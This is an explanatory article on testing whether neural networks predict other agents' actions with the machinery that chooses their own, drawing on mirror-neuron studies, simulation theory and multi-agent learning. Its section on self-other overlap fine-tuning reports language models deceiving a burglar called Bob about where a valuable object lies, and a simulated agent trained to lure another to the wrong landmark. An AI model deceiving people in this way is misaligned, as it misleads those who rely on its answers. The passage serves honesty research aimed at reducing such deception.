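# How to test whether a neural network predicts others' actions with the machinery that produces its own

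## What the question asks and what "shared machinery" can mean

Many neural networks that deal with other agents both choose their own actions and predict what others will do. A program that plays a board game, for example, has to choose its own moves, and it plays better if it can also predict its opponent's replies. The two abilities could depend on the same internal parts, on separate parts of the network, or on some mixture. Philosophers and neuroscientists have argued over the same question about brains since the 1980s and 1990s, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. Networks are easier to test than animals because a researcher can read and alter any part of one, but the researcher still has to define "the same parts", which is the harder problem.

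In an invented example, a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) plays a game on a seven-by-seven grid. It controls an agent that collects apples, while another agent collects pears. At each step, each agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays put. The network receives a description of the grid, followed by a marker for either its own next move or a prediction of the other agent's. In both cases it picks one of the same five moves.

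The network is in the *acting role* when it outputs its own action, and in the *predicting role* when it forecasts another agent's action. It can also make a *self-prediction*, a forecast of what it would do itself, without acting. In the invented game, a marker would stand for the question "where would you go from here?", and the agent would stay where it is. Acting and predicting differ both in whose move is at issue and in whether the output is a move or a forecast. Self-prediction is useful because it differs from acting only in the second way.

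### The parts of a network

A network's *weights* are the numbers set during training and fixed afterward. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes for each input, and a *unit* is a position in the network that holds one activation. The network computes in a series of *layers*, each working on the results of earlier ones.

A transformer cuts its input into tokens (for a language model, words or pieces of words; for the invented player, the contents of squares and the marker at the end). At each token's position it keeps a running list of numbers called the *residual stream*. Suppose that the invented network has four layers and a stream of 128 numbers. A layer does not replace the stream. It reads it, computes something and adds the result:

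new stream = old stream + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward block

An *attention head* brings information from other positions to the current one, for example from the square that holds the nearest apple to the marker at the end. The feed-forward block then processes the information at each position. Because everything passes through one running sum, a researcher can remove or replace a single head's contribution and still run the rest of the network.

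The 128 numbers also define a point in a 128-dimensional space. A *direction* in that space defines a fixed weighted sum of the numbers, and a *subspace* is a set of directions that can carry one kind of information separately from the rest. If two subspaces are at right angles, a change within one does not affect any reading taken from the other. A *component* is anything a researcher can single out and intervene on, such as a unit, a head, a layer or a subspace.

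### Four claims that "shared" can make

Someone who holds that a network predicts others with its own machinery may be making any of four claims:

- The network uses the same weights in both roles.
- The same units are active, or do necessary work, in both roles.
- The network represents its own action and the other agent's action in the same subspace, so that the pattern for "left" is one pattern whoever is moving.
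- The network follows the same procedure in both roles, for instance finding the nearest target, then the shortest path to it, then the first step on that path.

A toy calculation, also invented, shows how these come apart. An apple lies in a left box or a right box, and a network keeps track of where each agent would take the apple to be, given what that agent has seen. Write *s* for the estimate that belongs to the network's own agent and *o* for the other agent's, with −1 for left and +1 for right. One small block of weights does all the updating, and the network runs it twice at each step, once for each agent:

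new estimate = old estimate + k × (true place − old estimate)

Here k is 1 if the agent was looking and 0 if not. So the weights and the procedure are the same for both agents. Now let the network store the results in two units, u₁ = s + o and u₂ = s − o.

Both agents see the apple on the left, so s = o = −1, which gives u₁ = −2 and u₂ = 0. Somebody then moves the apple to the right while only the other agent is looking. Now o = +1 and s is still −1, so u₁ = 0 and u₂ = −2. Both units have changed although only the other agent's estimate did, and both would also have changed if only the network's own agent had been looking. A researcher who recorded one unit at a time would correctly conclude that both units serve both agents. But the two estimates lie along perpendicular directions, since (u₁ + u₂)/2 = s and (u₁ − u₂)/2 = o. Adding some amount to u₁ and subtracting the same amount from u₂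 therefore changes the other agent's estimate but not the network's own. In this example, the two agents share weights, units and procedure but have separate subspaces.

Other combinations are just as easy to build. Two copies of the updating block, trained separately, could learn the same rule without sharing any weights. Conversely, the invented grid player might work out a shortest path when the marker is set for its own move, but repeat the other agent's last move when the marker is set for a forecast. It would then use one set of weights to run two procedures. And since both roles must end in one of the same five moves, the last layer will probably produce "left" in much the same way for both, even if the earlier computations are very different.

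It also matters which part of the computation is shared. Any network that uses the same grid to choose its own moves and to predict another agent's will probably reuse whatever recognises apples and walls. Few people would count this sharing as predicting others with one's own action machinery. The interesting part is the computation that turns a description of the situation into a choice of move.

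### The mirror neuron recordings

The question owes much of its present form to recordings made in Parma in the 1990s. Gallese, Fadiga and colleagues (1996), in *Action recognition in the premotor cortex*, recorded 532 neurons, one at a time, in area F5 of two macaque monkeys. This part of the premotor cortex was already known to fire when a monkey grasps, holds or tears something. The experimenters compared each neuron's activity when the monkey handled food and objects and when it watched a person do so. Ninety-two neurons, about one in six, fired in both conditions and are called *mirror neurons*. By analogy, a *mirror unit* in a network is active both when the network produces an action and when it observes or predicts the same action by another.

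The performed and observed actions that activated a neuron often matched only loosely. In 29 of the 92 neurons, they matched in both the type of action and how it was done, such as a grasp between thumb and index finger. In 56, the actions were related but not identical, and 46 of these neurons fired when the monkey performed one particular action but when it watched any of two or more. In the remaining 7, Gallese and colleagues found no clear relation. Another 25 neurons responded to watched actions but had no motor response. So even within this small area, some neurons responded in both conditions and others in only one, and a neuron that fires for one performed action and several observed ones hardly signals the same thing each time. Later recordings directly addressed the separate question of whether whole populations of neurons use one code for both.

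Work on networks needs controls similar to those used with the monkeys. A monkey that grasps a raisin also sees its own hand, so a purely visual neuron could pass for a mirror neuron. Gallese and colleagues therefore had the monkeys grasp in the dark, and all 14 neurons tested this way still fired. A watching monkey might also be making small movements, but recordings from hand and mouth muscles showed none, and none of 49 neurons in the primary motor cortex fired during observation. Finally, the monkey might have been preparing to copy what it saw. But the neurons stopped firing when the food moved within the monkey's reach and started again only when the monkey grasped it, whereas preparation would have come before the grasp.

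From these results, Gallese and colleagues concluded that understanding an action means mapping it onto one's own motor repertoire. An animal that acts can predict what its action will bring about. If watching somebody else evokes the activity that normally represents the observer's own action, they argued, the observer can recognise the action's meaning from the similarity between the two. *Premotor cortex and the recognition of motor actions* (1996) puts this motor representation "at the basis of the understanding of motor events".

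The recordings show only that some neurons are active in both conditions. Whether an observer needs those neurons to understand actions has to be tested with patients and brain stimulation. Gallese and colleagues themselves pointed to another region, the superior temporal sulcus, where neurons have strikingly similar visual responses but no movement-related activity, so much of the visual processing of actions evidently happens outside the motor system.

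The word "understanding" was also disputed. Catmur (2014), in *Unconvincing support for role of mirror neurons in "action understanding"*, objected that nobody had defined it clearly, and that writers had used it for perceiving an action, identifying its goal and working out the actor's intention. Lingnau and Downing (2024), in *Action Understanding*, collect competing definitions. The 1996 definition describes an ability to recognise that somebody is acting, tell the action from similar ones and respond appropriately. In a 2001 formulation from the same research group, we understand actions *when* we map what we see onto our own motor representation. If we take this as a definition, no experiment could show understanding without the motor system. Criticism, notably from Gregory Hickok, has since led to a more cautious reappraisal, according to *What Else Is Happening to the Mirror Neurons*,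 a survey of research from 1996 to 2024.

Forecasting is a better-defined target than understanding because one can score a forecast against what the other agent does next. Most early mirror neuron work did not test forecasting, because the monkey watched the action as it happened. Umiltà, Kohler and colleagues (2001) came closest in *I Know What You Are Doing*, where they hid the last part of the action behind a screen. Of the 37 mirror neurons they tested, 19 still responded. This suggests that neural activity can run ahead of what the monkey sees, although the monkey did not have to report a prediction.

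### Simulation, or a separate body of knowledge

By then, philosophers had been debating a similar idea for about ten years. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed it in separate articles in 1986, and Alvin Goldman became an early and influential defender (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation*, 1997). In 1998 Goldman and Vittorio Gallese, of the Parma group, connected the idea with mirror neurons.

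This is the *simulation view*, and its standard illustration is a game. To work out what my chess opponent will do, I pretend to have the beliefs and goals that I think she has, and I feed them into the mechanism with which I make my own decisions. I then attribute the resulting decision to her instead of acting on it. Defenders of the view call this running the mechanism "off-line". The view is attractive because somebody who already has a working decision-making mechanism does not need to store a separate account of how people decide.

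The rival view is called *theory-theory*. Its defenders hold that people have a tacit psychological theory, a body of general information about how beliefs and desires lead to behaviour, and that they reason from it much as they reason about anything else. A chess player would predict her opponent's next move from the knowledge that people usually rescue a threatened queen, without running her own decision-making as if she were in the opponent's position. The developmental psychologists Alison Gopnik and Josef Perner argued against simulation, though Perner later accepted a hybrid of the two views.

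Simulation theorists disagree about what counts as simulation, and their disagreement matters for networks. Goldman defined it by resemblance, so my imagined state has to be like the state it stands for. Susan Hurley replied that resemblance is not enough, because a similar state could be calculated from detailed information about how such states arise, which is what theory-theory describes. She required reuse of the same mechanism. Goldman answered that reuse is not enough either. If I use my visual system to picture the Golden Gate Bridge while Lisa is looking at a banana, I am reusing the right mechanism but simulating nothing of hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's working definition requires both resemblance and reuse. For a network, this means that similar activations in the two roles do not prove reuse, and that an attention head active in both does not prove that it carries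 corresponding content.

Heal raised a different difficulty by imagining a mind with two decision-making mechanisms that follow the same logical principles, one for real beliefs and desires and the other for imagined ones. Heal thought a definition of simulation should leave mechanisms out, so that this mind could still count as simulating. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft preferred a single mechanism, partly because one is simpler than two, and partly because imagined decisions draw on real beliefs, which would be odd if the two systems ran in isolation. In the terms used above, the two mechanisms in Heal's example use the same procedure but different units. The argument about humans has to rely on intuition and indirect evidence, but researchers can, at least in principle, look inside a network for the second copy.

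Neither camp was writing about transformers, so we have to infer what each would expect to find inside one. On the simulation view, the invented grid player has components that turn a position and a goal into a move. When the network predicts another agent, other components supply these with that agent's position and preference for pears, and something keeps the network from making the resulting move itself. Damaging the move-choosing components should then impair both acting and predicting. If the network fails to substitute the other agent's preference for its own, it should predict that the other agent will head for the apples, as it would itself.

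On the theory view, the network instead holds regularities about the other agent, such as "goes for the nearest pear, and prefers to go round walls on the left". The components that store these regularities should be of little use for choosing the network's own moves, so damaging them should mostly leave its play intact. The network might also predict an agent whose style of play it could not produce itself. A real network could combine the two views, for example by storing facts about the other agent's goals separately but using the same path-finder to predict that agent's moves and plan its own. Such a mixture seems at least as likely as either pure case.

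### Why language models complicate the matter

In the grid game, it is obvious which output is a move and which is a forecast, but in a language model it is not. At each position in a text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. It processes a conversation with a chatbot as a single text in which markers separate the user's turns from the assistant's. The same calculation can run in both kinds of turn, but the result is used differently. In the assistant's turn, the software picks a token according to the probabilities and sends it out, so the prediction becomes an action. In the user's turn, a person supplies the words and the model's probabilities normally go unused.

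So the claim about weights is true of a chat model from the start, and we learn almost nothing from it. Developers train the assistant's turns further, on what makes a good reply, and this may well change how the model computes them. It therefore seems too quick to conclude that the model is always predicting and that the assistant is just another character whose lines it forecasts. But because this is possible, we can't assume a boundary between acting and predicting inside the model just because the transcript has one.

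A researcher can also ask the chatbot directly what a user will say next. The answer is a prediction about someone else, but the model gives it in the assistant's turn, so giving the prediction is itself one of the model's actions. Part of any overlap with its ordinary behaviour will therefore come simply from composing a reply. Reading the model's probabilities in the user's turn avoids this problem, but it tests a prediction that the model never states. There is no strong reason to expect studies that use different methods to agree.

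### What depends on the answer

The practical question is whether developers can change a network's model of other agents without changing how the network itself behaves. Suppose the invented grid player meets a new opponent that ignores pears and blocks the way, and its designers retrain it to predict this opponent's moves. If the network predicts with the same components that choose its own moves, it may start blocking too, whereas with separate components its play could stay the same. Developers face the same problem, with more at stake, when they want a language model to anticipate how a swindler will write so that it can warn the victim, or when they train dishonesty out of a model but still want it to recognise dishonesty in others.

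Which sense of "shared" matters depends on how the network is changed. If the two subspaces are separate, someone can edit the activations in one without affecting the other while the network runs, even where every unit serves both roles, as in the case of the two boxes. Retraining is more likely to affect both roles, because each step that improves the forecasts adjusts the weights that produce them, including any that the network also uses when it acts.

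## What architecture and training settle before any test

A researcher can answer part of the question from the network's code and training record, without recording activations. The code shows which weights lie between the input and an action, and which lie between the input and a prediction of another agent's action. If the two sets are identical or have nothing in common, the researcher doesn't need an experiment to tell whether weights are shared. The training record shows what the developers rewarded and whether the other agents in the training data behaved differently from the network. Designs range from a predictor that never acts to an agent that can predict others only by running its own *policy*, the part of a network that turns a situation into a choice of action.

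### A network that only predicts

Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind built a separate predictor in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018). Their observer network predicts the behaviour of artificial agents from records of them moving around a small grid world. One part condenses an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers that characterises the agent. A second part does the same for the agent's moves so far in the current episode. A third part combines both lists with the current state of the grid to predict, for example, the agent's next move and the object it will end up collecting. Training adjusts all three parts to reduce the errors in these predictions.

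The observer also handled agents that lacked information. Some agents could detect only nearby squares. When the experimenters moved objects outside that range, neither the agents' behaviour nor the observer's forecasts changed much, although the observer's input covered the whole grid.

This observer never acts, so no part of it can both predict others' actions and produce its own. Suppose the designers of the invented grid player gave it a second transformer of this kind to forecast the pear collector's moves. The two transformers would share no weights or units, and damage to one could not change what the other outputs for a given grid. They could still follow the same procedure. If the pear collector always takes the shortest path, the observer may well learn to find shortest paths, as the policy has for apples. The result would resemble Heal's imagined mind with two decision-making mechanisms.

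Separation is often only partial. A smaller design adds a forecasting layer on top of the policy network. In the invented player, a layer that turns the 128 numbers of the residual stream into scores for five moves needs only 640 weights. If the developers stop the forecast errors from flowing back into the lower layers, the policy computes exactly what it did before, and the new layer can use only the information about the other agent that the policy already held. If they let the errors flow back, the lower layers change to suit both acting and forecasting. Damage to a lower layer could impair both in either case, but training on forecasts helps shape what that layer does only in the second.

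### An agent that predicts with its own policy

Roberta Raileanu and colleagues took the opposite approach in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They worked with small two-player games in which an agent's reward can depend on a partner's hidden goal. Their method, Self Other-Modeling, uses the agent's policy for both roles and exchanges the inputs:

own move = policy(own position, own goal, guess at the other's goal)

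forecast = policy(other's position, guess at the other's goal, own goal)

The agent then compares its forecast with what the other does and adjusts the guess. Suppose that a pear lies to the left of the other agent and an apple to its right, and let *w* be the weight that the guess puts on pears. The policy would step left with probability 0.8 if its goal were pears and 0.1 if its goal were apples. A real network would not combine the two goals so neatly, but for simplicity let the forecast be a mixture:

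forecast probability of "left" = 0.8w + 0.1(1 − w)

With *w* at 0.5, the forecast probability that the other agent steps left is 0.45. The agent then steps left. The usual penalty for a forecast, −log(probability), is 0.80 here, and the method adjusts *w* to reduce it. One update with step size 0.1 raises *w* to about 0.66 and the forecast to 0.56. The policy's weights stay fixed, so only *w* changes as the method adapts to this partner.

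This method implements the simulation view as a program, and it has the weakness that critics of simulation would expect. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) point out that it assumes both agents have similar rewards and has to keep optimising the inferred goals. If the other agent has a habit that no goal would produce in the policy, such as always going round walls on the left, the method can only pick the goal that comes closest to fitting. Even in this method, the step that exchanges the inputs and the procedure that updates the guess are used only for prediction. Empathic Deep Q-Learning, a 2019 method that simulates another agent's perspective, also has parts used only for prediction, and according to Carauleanu and colleagues it relies on mechanisms coded by hand.

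In self-play, the guess is unnecessary because the opponent is the same policy with the same goal. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned chess, shogi and Go this way. Its network receives the board from the viewpoint of the side to move, and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. When the program looks ahead, it predicts the opponent's replies by running the same network on the board from the opponent's side. The design therefore establishes, without any experiment, that the same weights, units, subspaces and procedure produce the move probabilities for both sides.

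The answer is less clear if a network trained by self-play has a separate output for forecasts. Its opponent makes exactly the moves that the network would make from the other side of the board, so the network can predict perfectly either by reusing its policy or by learning a second copy of it. Only intervening on the network's components could distinguish these two possibilities, because both would produce the same mistakes about an unfamiliar opponent.

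### Units that respond to both players

Training may still produce sharing when the architecture neither requires it nor rules it out. For the master's dissertation *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, Wyrick (2025) looked for mirror units in very small networks that play a game called Frog and Toad. Two players advance along a 32-square strip of ground that scrolls only if both keep moving. A player that runs out of energy is stuck, a state Wyrick calls distress, until it catches a fly or its partner gives it some energy. The network receives the state of the game as 100 numbers and picks one of four actions for Frog: hop forward, jump for a fly, leap five squares, or help Toad. Wyrick generated about six million states by random play, wrote a function to label each with roughly the best action, and trained networks to reproduce the labels.

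To find mirror units, Wyrick measured how far each unit's average activation rose above its level in calm states, once when only Frog was in distress and once when only Toad was:

unit's score = the smaller of the two rises

index = sum of all scores ÷ number of units

A unit that responds to only one player scores close to zero or below. One example network had two hidden layers of 17 units and chose the labelled action in 92% of test states. One of its first-layer units had an average activation of 0.005 in calm states, 0.048 with Frog in distress and 0.040 with Toad in distress, so its score is 0.035. Wyrick identified this unit and three others in the layer as mirror candidates. Two more responded mainly to Toad.

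Across 50 training configurations and more than 3,500 saved checkpoints, the index was highest in networks with one or two hidden layers of 9 to 15 units. Wyrick attributes this to limited capacity, which forces the network to reuse units, combined with the players' dependence on each other and some ambiguity about which player is which. However, the low-scoring networks that Wyrick lists had also learned the game less well, with validation losses of about 0.08 compared with 0.054 to 0.059 for the high scorers, which weakens the comparison. Wyrick also found that the index peaks early in training and then declines while the loss keeps falling. A researcher could therefore find mirror units in an early checkpoint and far weaker ones in the finished network.

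The input format may explain the candidates' responses more simply. Wyrick's encoding marks a hopping Frog with 4 and a hopping Toad with 5, but marks either player in distress with 9. A unit that only sums this part of the input will become more active when either player gets into distress, because 9 is larger than 4 or 5. Its activation will rise further when both are in distress, as the candidates' activations did. The unit described above reached 0.101. Wyrick attributes this further rise to uncertainty about identity, since two 9s no longer show which player is Frog, but a summing unit with a threshold would behave the same way.

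The index also appears to count the network's outputs. For a network with 22 hidden units, dividing the summed scores by the index in Wyrick's table gives 26, which matches the 22 hidden units plus the four actions. If so, any action that becomes more likely when either player is stuck would raise the index, even if no hidden unit responded to both cases.

Wyrick then traced the strongest weights from the four candidate units to the outputs. All four feed a second-layer unit that mainly drives the leap, which gets Frog past rough ground. The two Toad units feed another second-layer unit that drives helping, and a third receives both kinds of input and also drives helping. Wyrick describes this last pathway as a functional basis for affective empathy. The evidence consists of weights and average activations from a single checkpoint, and Wyrick did not remove any units to see which actions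 would change. The network never predicts Toad's next move, so the study is relevant to the acting half of the question and to how a network that chooses actions uses information about itself and another agent.

### Correlated activity in two interacting agents

Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, did intervene, though they began with a different kind of sharing. They recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two mice at once while the animals interacted freely. They then looked for a direction in the activity of each brain such that the two readings rose and fell together as strongly as possible. If X and Y hold the activity of the two animals over time, the directions come from the matrix of covariances between every neuron in X and every neuron in Y:

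XᵀY = UΣVᵀ

The first column of U is a direction in the first animal's activity, and the first column of V is the corresponding direction in the second animal's. Directions along which the two animals' activity correlates above chance make up the "shared" subspace. It accounted for about 30% of the variance in inhibitory neurons and about 5% in excitatory ones. The researchers found no such directions when a divider separated the mice, which suggests that the correlation depends on the interaction.

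Zhang and colleagues applied the same analysis to artificial agents they had trained to interact. Shared dynamics emerged along with social behaviour. When they selectively disrupted the components contributing to these dynamics, the agents performed substantially fewer social actions. UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior*, the university's summary, calls this direct evidence that synchronised patterns "causally drive social interactions".

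That conclusion is stronger than the intervention supports. Disrupting a component removes both its correlation with the partner and whatever information it carries, and the agents may have needed only the information.

"Shared" here also relates two networks, whereas the four earlier senses relate two roles of one network. Suppose one grid player steps aside whenever another approaches. A unit that signals only "step aside" in the first will correlate with a unit that signals only "approach" in the second, although neither serves both roles. The mouse results are more relevant, since the shared subspace in inhibitory neurons arose from both the animal's own behaviour and its partner's. UCLA Health likewise reports that the shared dynamics reflect each individual's representation of what the other is doing, beyond coordination. So the disrupted components plausibly carry information about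 a partner and contribute to the agent's own actions, but counting social actions cannot show whether they also produce forecasts.

### Training watched and performed actions to match

Developers can also add a loss term that rewards similar activations. *Embodied Representation Alignment with Mirror Neurons* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for two networks with separate weights. One takes a video of a robot arm as input and identifies the instruction the arm is carrying out. The other receives camera images and an instruction and moves the arm. A linear layer on each network maps its activations into a common space of 1,024 dimensions, and the added term rewards the two networks' mapped activations for being close when the recorded and performed actions share an instruction.

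Write *u* for a mapped activation from the watching network and *e* for one from the performing network. For the *i*th pair in a batch, the loss is

−log [ exp(sim(uᵢ, eᵢ)/τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(sim(uᵢ, eⱼ)/τ) ]

Here "sim" is the cosine of the angle between the two activations, the sum runs over every *e* in the batch, and τ is a constant, normally 0.1. The method averages this expression with the same one in the other direction. The loss depends only on relative similarity. If a watched action has similarity 0.9 with its partner and 0.6 with each of three other actions, the loss is about 0.14. If the similarity with the other three is 0.8 instead, the loss rises to 0.74. The networks therefore have to keep different actions apart as well as bring matching ones together. The full training loss adds half of this alignment loss to the ordinary losses of the two tasks.

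Average recognition accuracy over 18 types of task rose from 71.6% to 74.9%, and the robot's success rate rose from 85.3% to 88.8%. Its success at sorting shapes rose from 49.3% to 66.7%, but its success at screwing in a light bulb fell from 92% to 88%.

These gains show that matched representations can help both tasks, but the two networks still share no weights or units. Zhu and colleagues also found considerable similarity without joint training. Using a frozen version of each network and training only the two linear maps, they could match watched to performed actions with more than 60% accuracy. They suggest that both networks had converged on a representation of the same underlying reality. A simpler possible explanation is that both networks encode language. The performing network receives the instruction as part of its input, and the watching network was built to match videos with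 text, so the maps may largely be aligning two encodings of the same sentence.

One of the study's comparisons fits this explanation. When Zhu and colleagues paired actions by general type, so that opening the top drawer matched opening the bottom one, almost all of the benefit disappeared at the same value of τ, with recognition back at 71.6% and the robot's success at 85.7%. Even if this explanation is wrong, resemblance is not the same as reuse, as Hurley objected to Goldman. The watching network also classifies a complete video, so the study tests action recognition, not forecasting.

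### Self-other overlap fine-tuning

Carauleanu and colleagues applied a similar idea within single language models to make them more honest. In their main test, the prompt places the model in a house with a burglar called Bob. It tells the model which room holds an expensive object and which holds a cheap one, and that the model wants to steal the expensive one itself. Bob asks where the expensive object is. The model's answer counts as deceptive if it points him to the cheap one.

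The training uses pairs of prompts that differ only in whom they mention. One tells the model that it has the goal of stealing an item and asks which room it would suggest to itself. Its partner says that Bob has the goal and asks which room the model would suggest to Bob. The researchers ran both prompts and recorded the output of the attention heads at one chosen layer, such as layer 20 in the model Gemma-2-27B. They then adjusted a small set of added weights to reduce

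loss = average of (activation for "yourself" − activation for "Bob")²

Deception fell sharply in all three models, although the loss contains no reward for honest answers. Explicitly asking the models to be honest had made almost no difference. The table gives values before and after training. The feed-forward distance is the same squared difference, averaged over all feed-forward layers. In the last column, the model and Bob have seen an object in different places, and the model has to report where Bob thinks it is.

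| Model | Deceptive answers | Feed-forward distance | Correct about Bob's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 73.6% → 17.3% | 0.107 → 0.078 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | 100% → 9.4% | 0.527 → 0.527 | 100% → 100% |
| CalmeRys-78B-Orpo-v0.1 | 100% → 2.7% | 0.593 → 0.315 | 100% → 95.2% |

Scores on MT-Bench, a general test of chatbots, hardly changed for Mistral and dropped by less than half a point out of ten for the two larger models. Their honesty also carried over to new stories. In one about a treasure hunt, their deceptive answers fell from about 100% to zero, but Mistral's stayed at 99.7%.

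On the mechanistic reading, the models became honest because they now represent Bob more like they represent themselves. Gemma fits this reading awkwardly, because its answers changed almost completely while the average distance in its feed-forward layers stayed the same. After seeing this, Carauleanu and colleagues measured the attention layers instead, where the distance had fallen from 11 to 7.67. But the training had directly reduced the distance at one attention layer, so some fall was to be expected whatever caused the honesty. A squared distance also depends on the size of the activations, and shrinking them all by about a sixth would produce the same drop without making the two patterns more alike. The methods for reading activations include better measures of similarity.

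The results on Bob's viewpoint rule out a crude version of the reading, in which the model can no longer tell itself from Bob. They are weaker evidence against subtler versions, because a test on which the untrained models score 100% may be too easy to reveal moderate damage. A comparison is still needed in which the same procedure pulls together two prompts about other people, such as Bob and Alice. If deception fell just as far, the overlap between self and other would not explain the drop.

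Carauleanu and colleagues also tried the method on a simple simulated agent, where a different explanation is easy to see. Only the blue agent has information about which of two landmarks is the goal, and the red agent follows blue. The researchers rewarded blue for luring red to the wrong landmark, and it learned to do so. They took the "self" activations from a situation with red out of range, and the "other" activations from the same situation with red's position added to the input. They then trained blue to reduce the difference between the two, adding a term to the training objective to keep its movements close to those of the original deceptive agent. Blue's behaviour came to resemble that of an agent trained without any reward for deception.

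But if a network's activations stay the same when red appears, the network is ignoring red, and an agent that ignores red cannot lure it anywhere. The same explanation covers another of their results, that overlap averaged over at least 500 episodes separated honest from deceptive agents with 100% accuracy. The honest agent heads for the goal and has little use for red's position.

None of these experiments compares acting with predicting. In the burglar prompts, the model makes a recommendation whether the recipient is Bob or the model itself, so it is acting in both. The method may still be relevant to a later test, because a model trained with it could show similar activations for itself and others in one layer just because its developers trained that layer to do so.

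### What to establish about a network before testing it

Each of these designs could mislead somebody who began with the activations. Before running a test, a researcher should find out the following:

- Does the network make forecasts, and at which output? A network that only acts may represent another agent in detail, but it has no predicting role to test.
- Which weights does each role use? This means tracing both roles from input to output, and checking whether forecast errors adjusted the common layers during training.
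- At what point does the computation depend on the role? Everything before that point is the same in both roles for a given situation, so overlap there is guaranteed.
- How does the input describe each agent? If the network's own state and the other's share a code, as distress does in Frog and Toad, a unit may respond to the code and not to the agents.
- How did the other agents in training behave? If they were copies of the network, correct forecasts cannot distinguish reuse from a second copy. If they had different goals, the researcher can construct divergent states, in which the network's own best action differs from the one the other agent will take.
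- Did any part of the loss reward similar activations, and in which layer?
- Which checkpoint is under test? Wyrick's networks changed considerably during training.

For the invented grid player, suppose that all four layers serve both roles, that errors from both roles adjusted every layer, and that the loss had no term for similarity. The other agent was always a pear collector, so divergent states are easy to find. The description of the grid comes first and the role marker last. If each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, as in most language models, the activations at the grid squares cannot depend on the marker, so for any one grid they are identical in both roles. The roles can differ only at the marker's position, where the network uses information from the squares to compute a move, so the tests should concentrate there.

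## Designing matched tests of predicting and acting

To compare predicting and acting inside a network, a researcher needs pairs of inputs that differ only in role. If the predicting inputs also involve longer paths, different words or a different set of answers, any difference in the activations may come from those. Similar activations can also mislead, because a network that cannot predict others may repeat its own choice when it has to give a forecast, and it would score well on many tests. Most of the work in designing a matched test is therefore choosing states that avoid both problems.

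### Setting up the invented test

In the invented example, the researcher prepares 2,400 grids and runs the network several times on each, changing only the final marker. The original game also allows staying put, but the researcher keeps only grids in which each agent has exactly one best move and that move is a step up, down, left or right. The network's answer is whichever of these four moves has the highest score, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time in both roles.

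The tests must exclude grids with ties because those grids have no single right answer. If the nearest apple is two squares up and two to the left, stepping up and stepping left are equally good.

The researcher can match difficulty almost exactly by including a twin of every grid, in which the two agents have swapped places and every apple has become a pear and vice versa. Choosing a move in the twin then poses the same path-finding problem as predicting the other agent's move in the original, so across the whole set, predicting and acting involve the same distances and walls. This works because both agents take shortest paths. If the pear collector moved at random one time in ten, the maximum possible accuracy would be lower for predictions than for moves.

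Suppose the network chooses the best move for its own agent in 90% of the grids and correctly predicts the other agent's move in 80%. Since the puzzles are equally hard, the gap must come from the network, perhaps because its training included fewer predictions than choices.

A control task requires the network to read the grid without choosing or predicting an action. The final marker specifies a square, and the network must classify its contents as an apple, a pear, a wall or nothing. Each answer is correct equally often, so chance is again 25%, and the network scores 95%. If damage to an attention head impairs all three tasks, the head probably helps the network to read the grid. If the damage impairs acting and predicting but not the control task, that is stronger evidence that the two share machinery beyond what the network uses to read the grid.

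This control covers only part of what the two roles share. Naming the contents of one square does not require finding a route, so a path-finder used in both roles would still be mistaken for machinery that chooses moves. A second control could ask for the number of steps between two named squares. The researcher would then know what is shared, although whether a shared path-finder counts as "action machinery" depends on how the term is defined.

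### Why the two agents must make different moves

Suppose that a network has no ability to predict and outputs its own choice whenever it sees the forecasting marker. It chooses correctly for itself 90% of the time. In states where both agents should make the same move, its "forecast" is therefore right 90% of the time as well. In divergent states, it is right only if it makes a mistake and the mistake happens to be the other agent's move. If its mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong moves, this happens in about 3.3% of cases. With a proportion *d* of divergent states, its score is

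score = 0.90 × (1 − d) + 0.033 × d

If one state in ten is divergent, this network scores 81% without predicting anything, slightly better than the invented player's 80%. If half the states are divergent, its score falls to 47%, and on the divergent states alone it is 3%.

So the invented test makes half of its grids divergent and reports the two halves separately. Suppose the player's 80% breaks down into 84% where the agents agree and 76% where they diverge. A player that scores 76% on divergent grids is clearly doing more than repeating its own choice. But divergent states rule out only this shortcut. They cannot show whether the network predicts the other agent's move by running its own policy from the other agent's side, as in self-play, or with a separate predictor.

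The researcher also has to balance the moves. There are sixteen combinations of the network's best move and the other agent's move, of which four agree and twelve diverge. With 300 grids for each agreeing combination and 100 for each divergent one, half the set is divergent and every move is the right answer equally often in each role. But the two moves are still related, because they agree in 50% of the grids instead of the 25% expected if they were independent. A classifier that reads the network's own move from the activations could therefore guess the other agent's move better than chance. Taking 100 grids from each of the sixteen combinations leaves 1,600 grids in which the two moves are independent.

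Wrong forecasts are also informative. In the divergent states, the player's forecast is wrong in 24% of cases. If these errors were unrelated to its own situation, each of the three wrong moves would be forecast in about 8% of cases. Suppose instead that the network's own best move is forecast in 14% of cases and the other two wrong moves in a combined 10%. Something about the network's own choice is then influencing the forecast.

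In the agreeing states, the researcher can also check whether the two kinds of error tend to occur together. The network gets its own move wrong in 10% of grids and the forecast wrong in 16%, so if the errors were unrelated, both answers would be wrong in 1.6%. A much higher figure would suggest a common cause. That cause could still be a misread wall, so the researcher should check the control task on the same grids.

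### Other differences between the conditions

Even with the same grids, the conditions may differ in ways that have nothing to do with who is moving.

- The final marker announces the role. A classifier can therefore tell the two roles apart from the activations even if the network does exactly the same thing in both. The researcher can train the network with several interchangeable markers for each role, leave one out for testing, and look for the *move* in the activations, since finding the role is trivial.
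- In the invented game, the network always wants apples and the other agent always wants pears. A component that searches for pears would then look like a component for predicting others. The remedy has to come during training, by adding a second partner that collects apples or by letting the network's own target vary from game to game.
- Language models receive the two conditions in different words, typically "you" for the model and a name for the other person. Researchers can vary wording and role separately. They can give the model's own character a name and ask what that character does, or address the model as "you" while asking about someone else.
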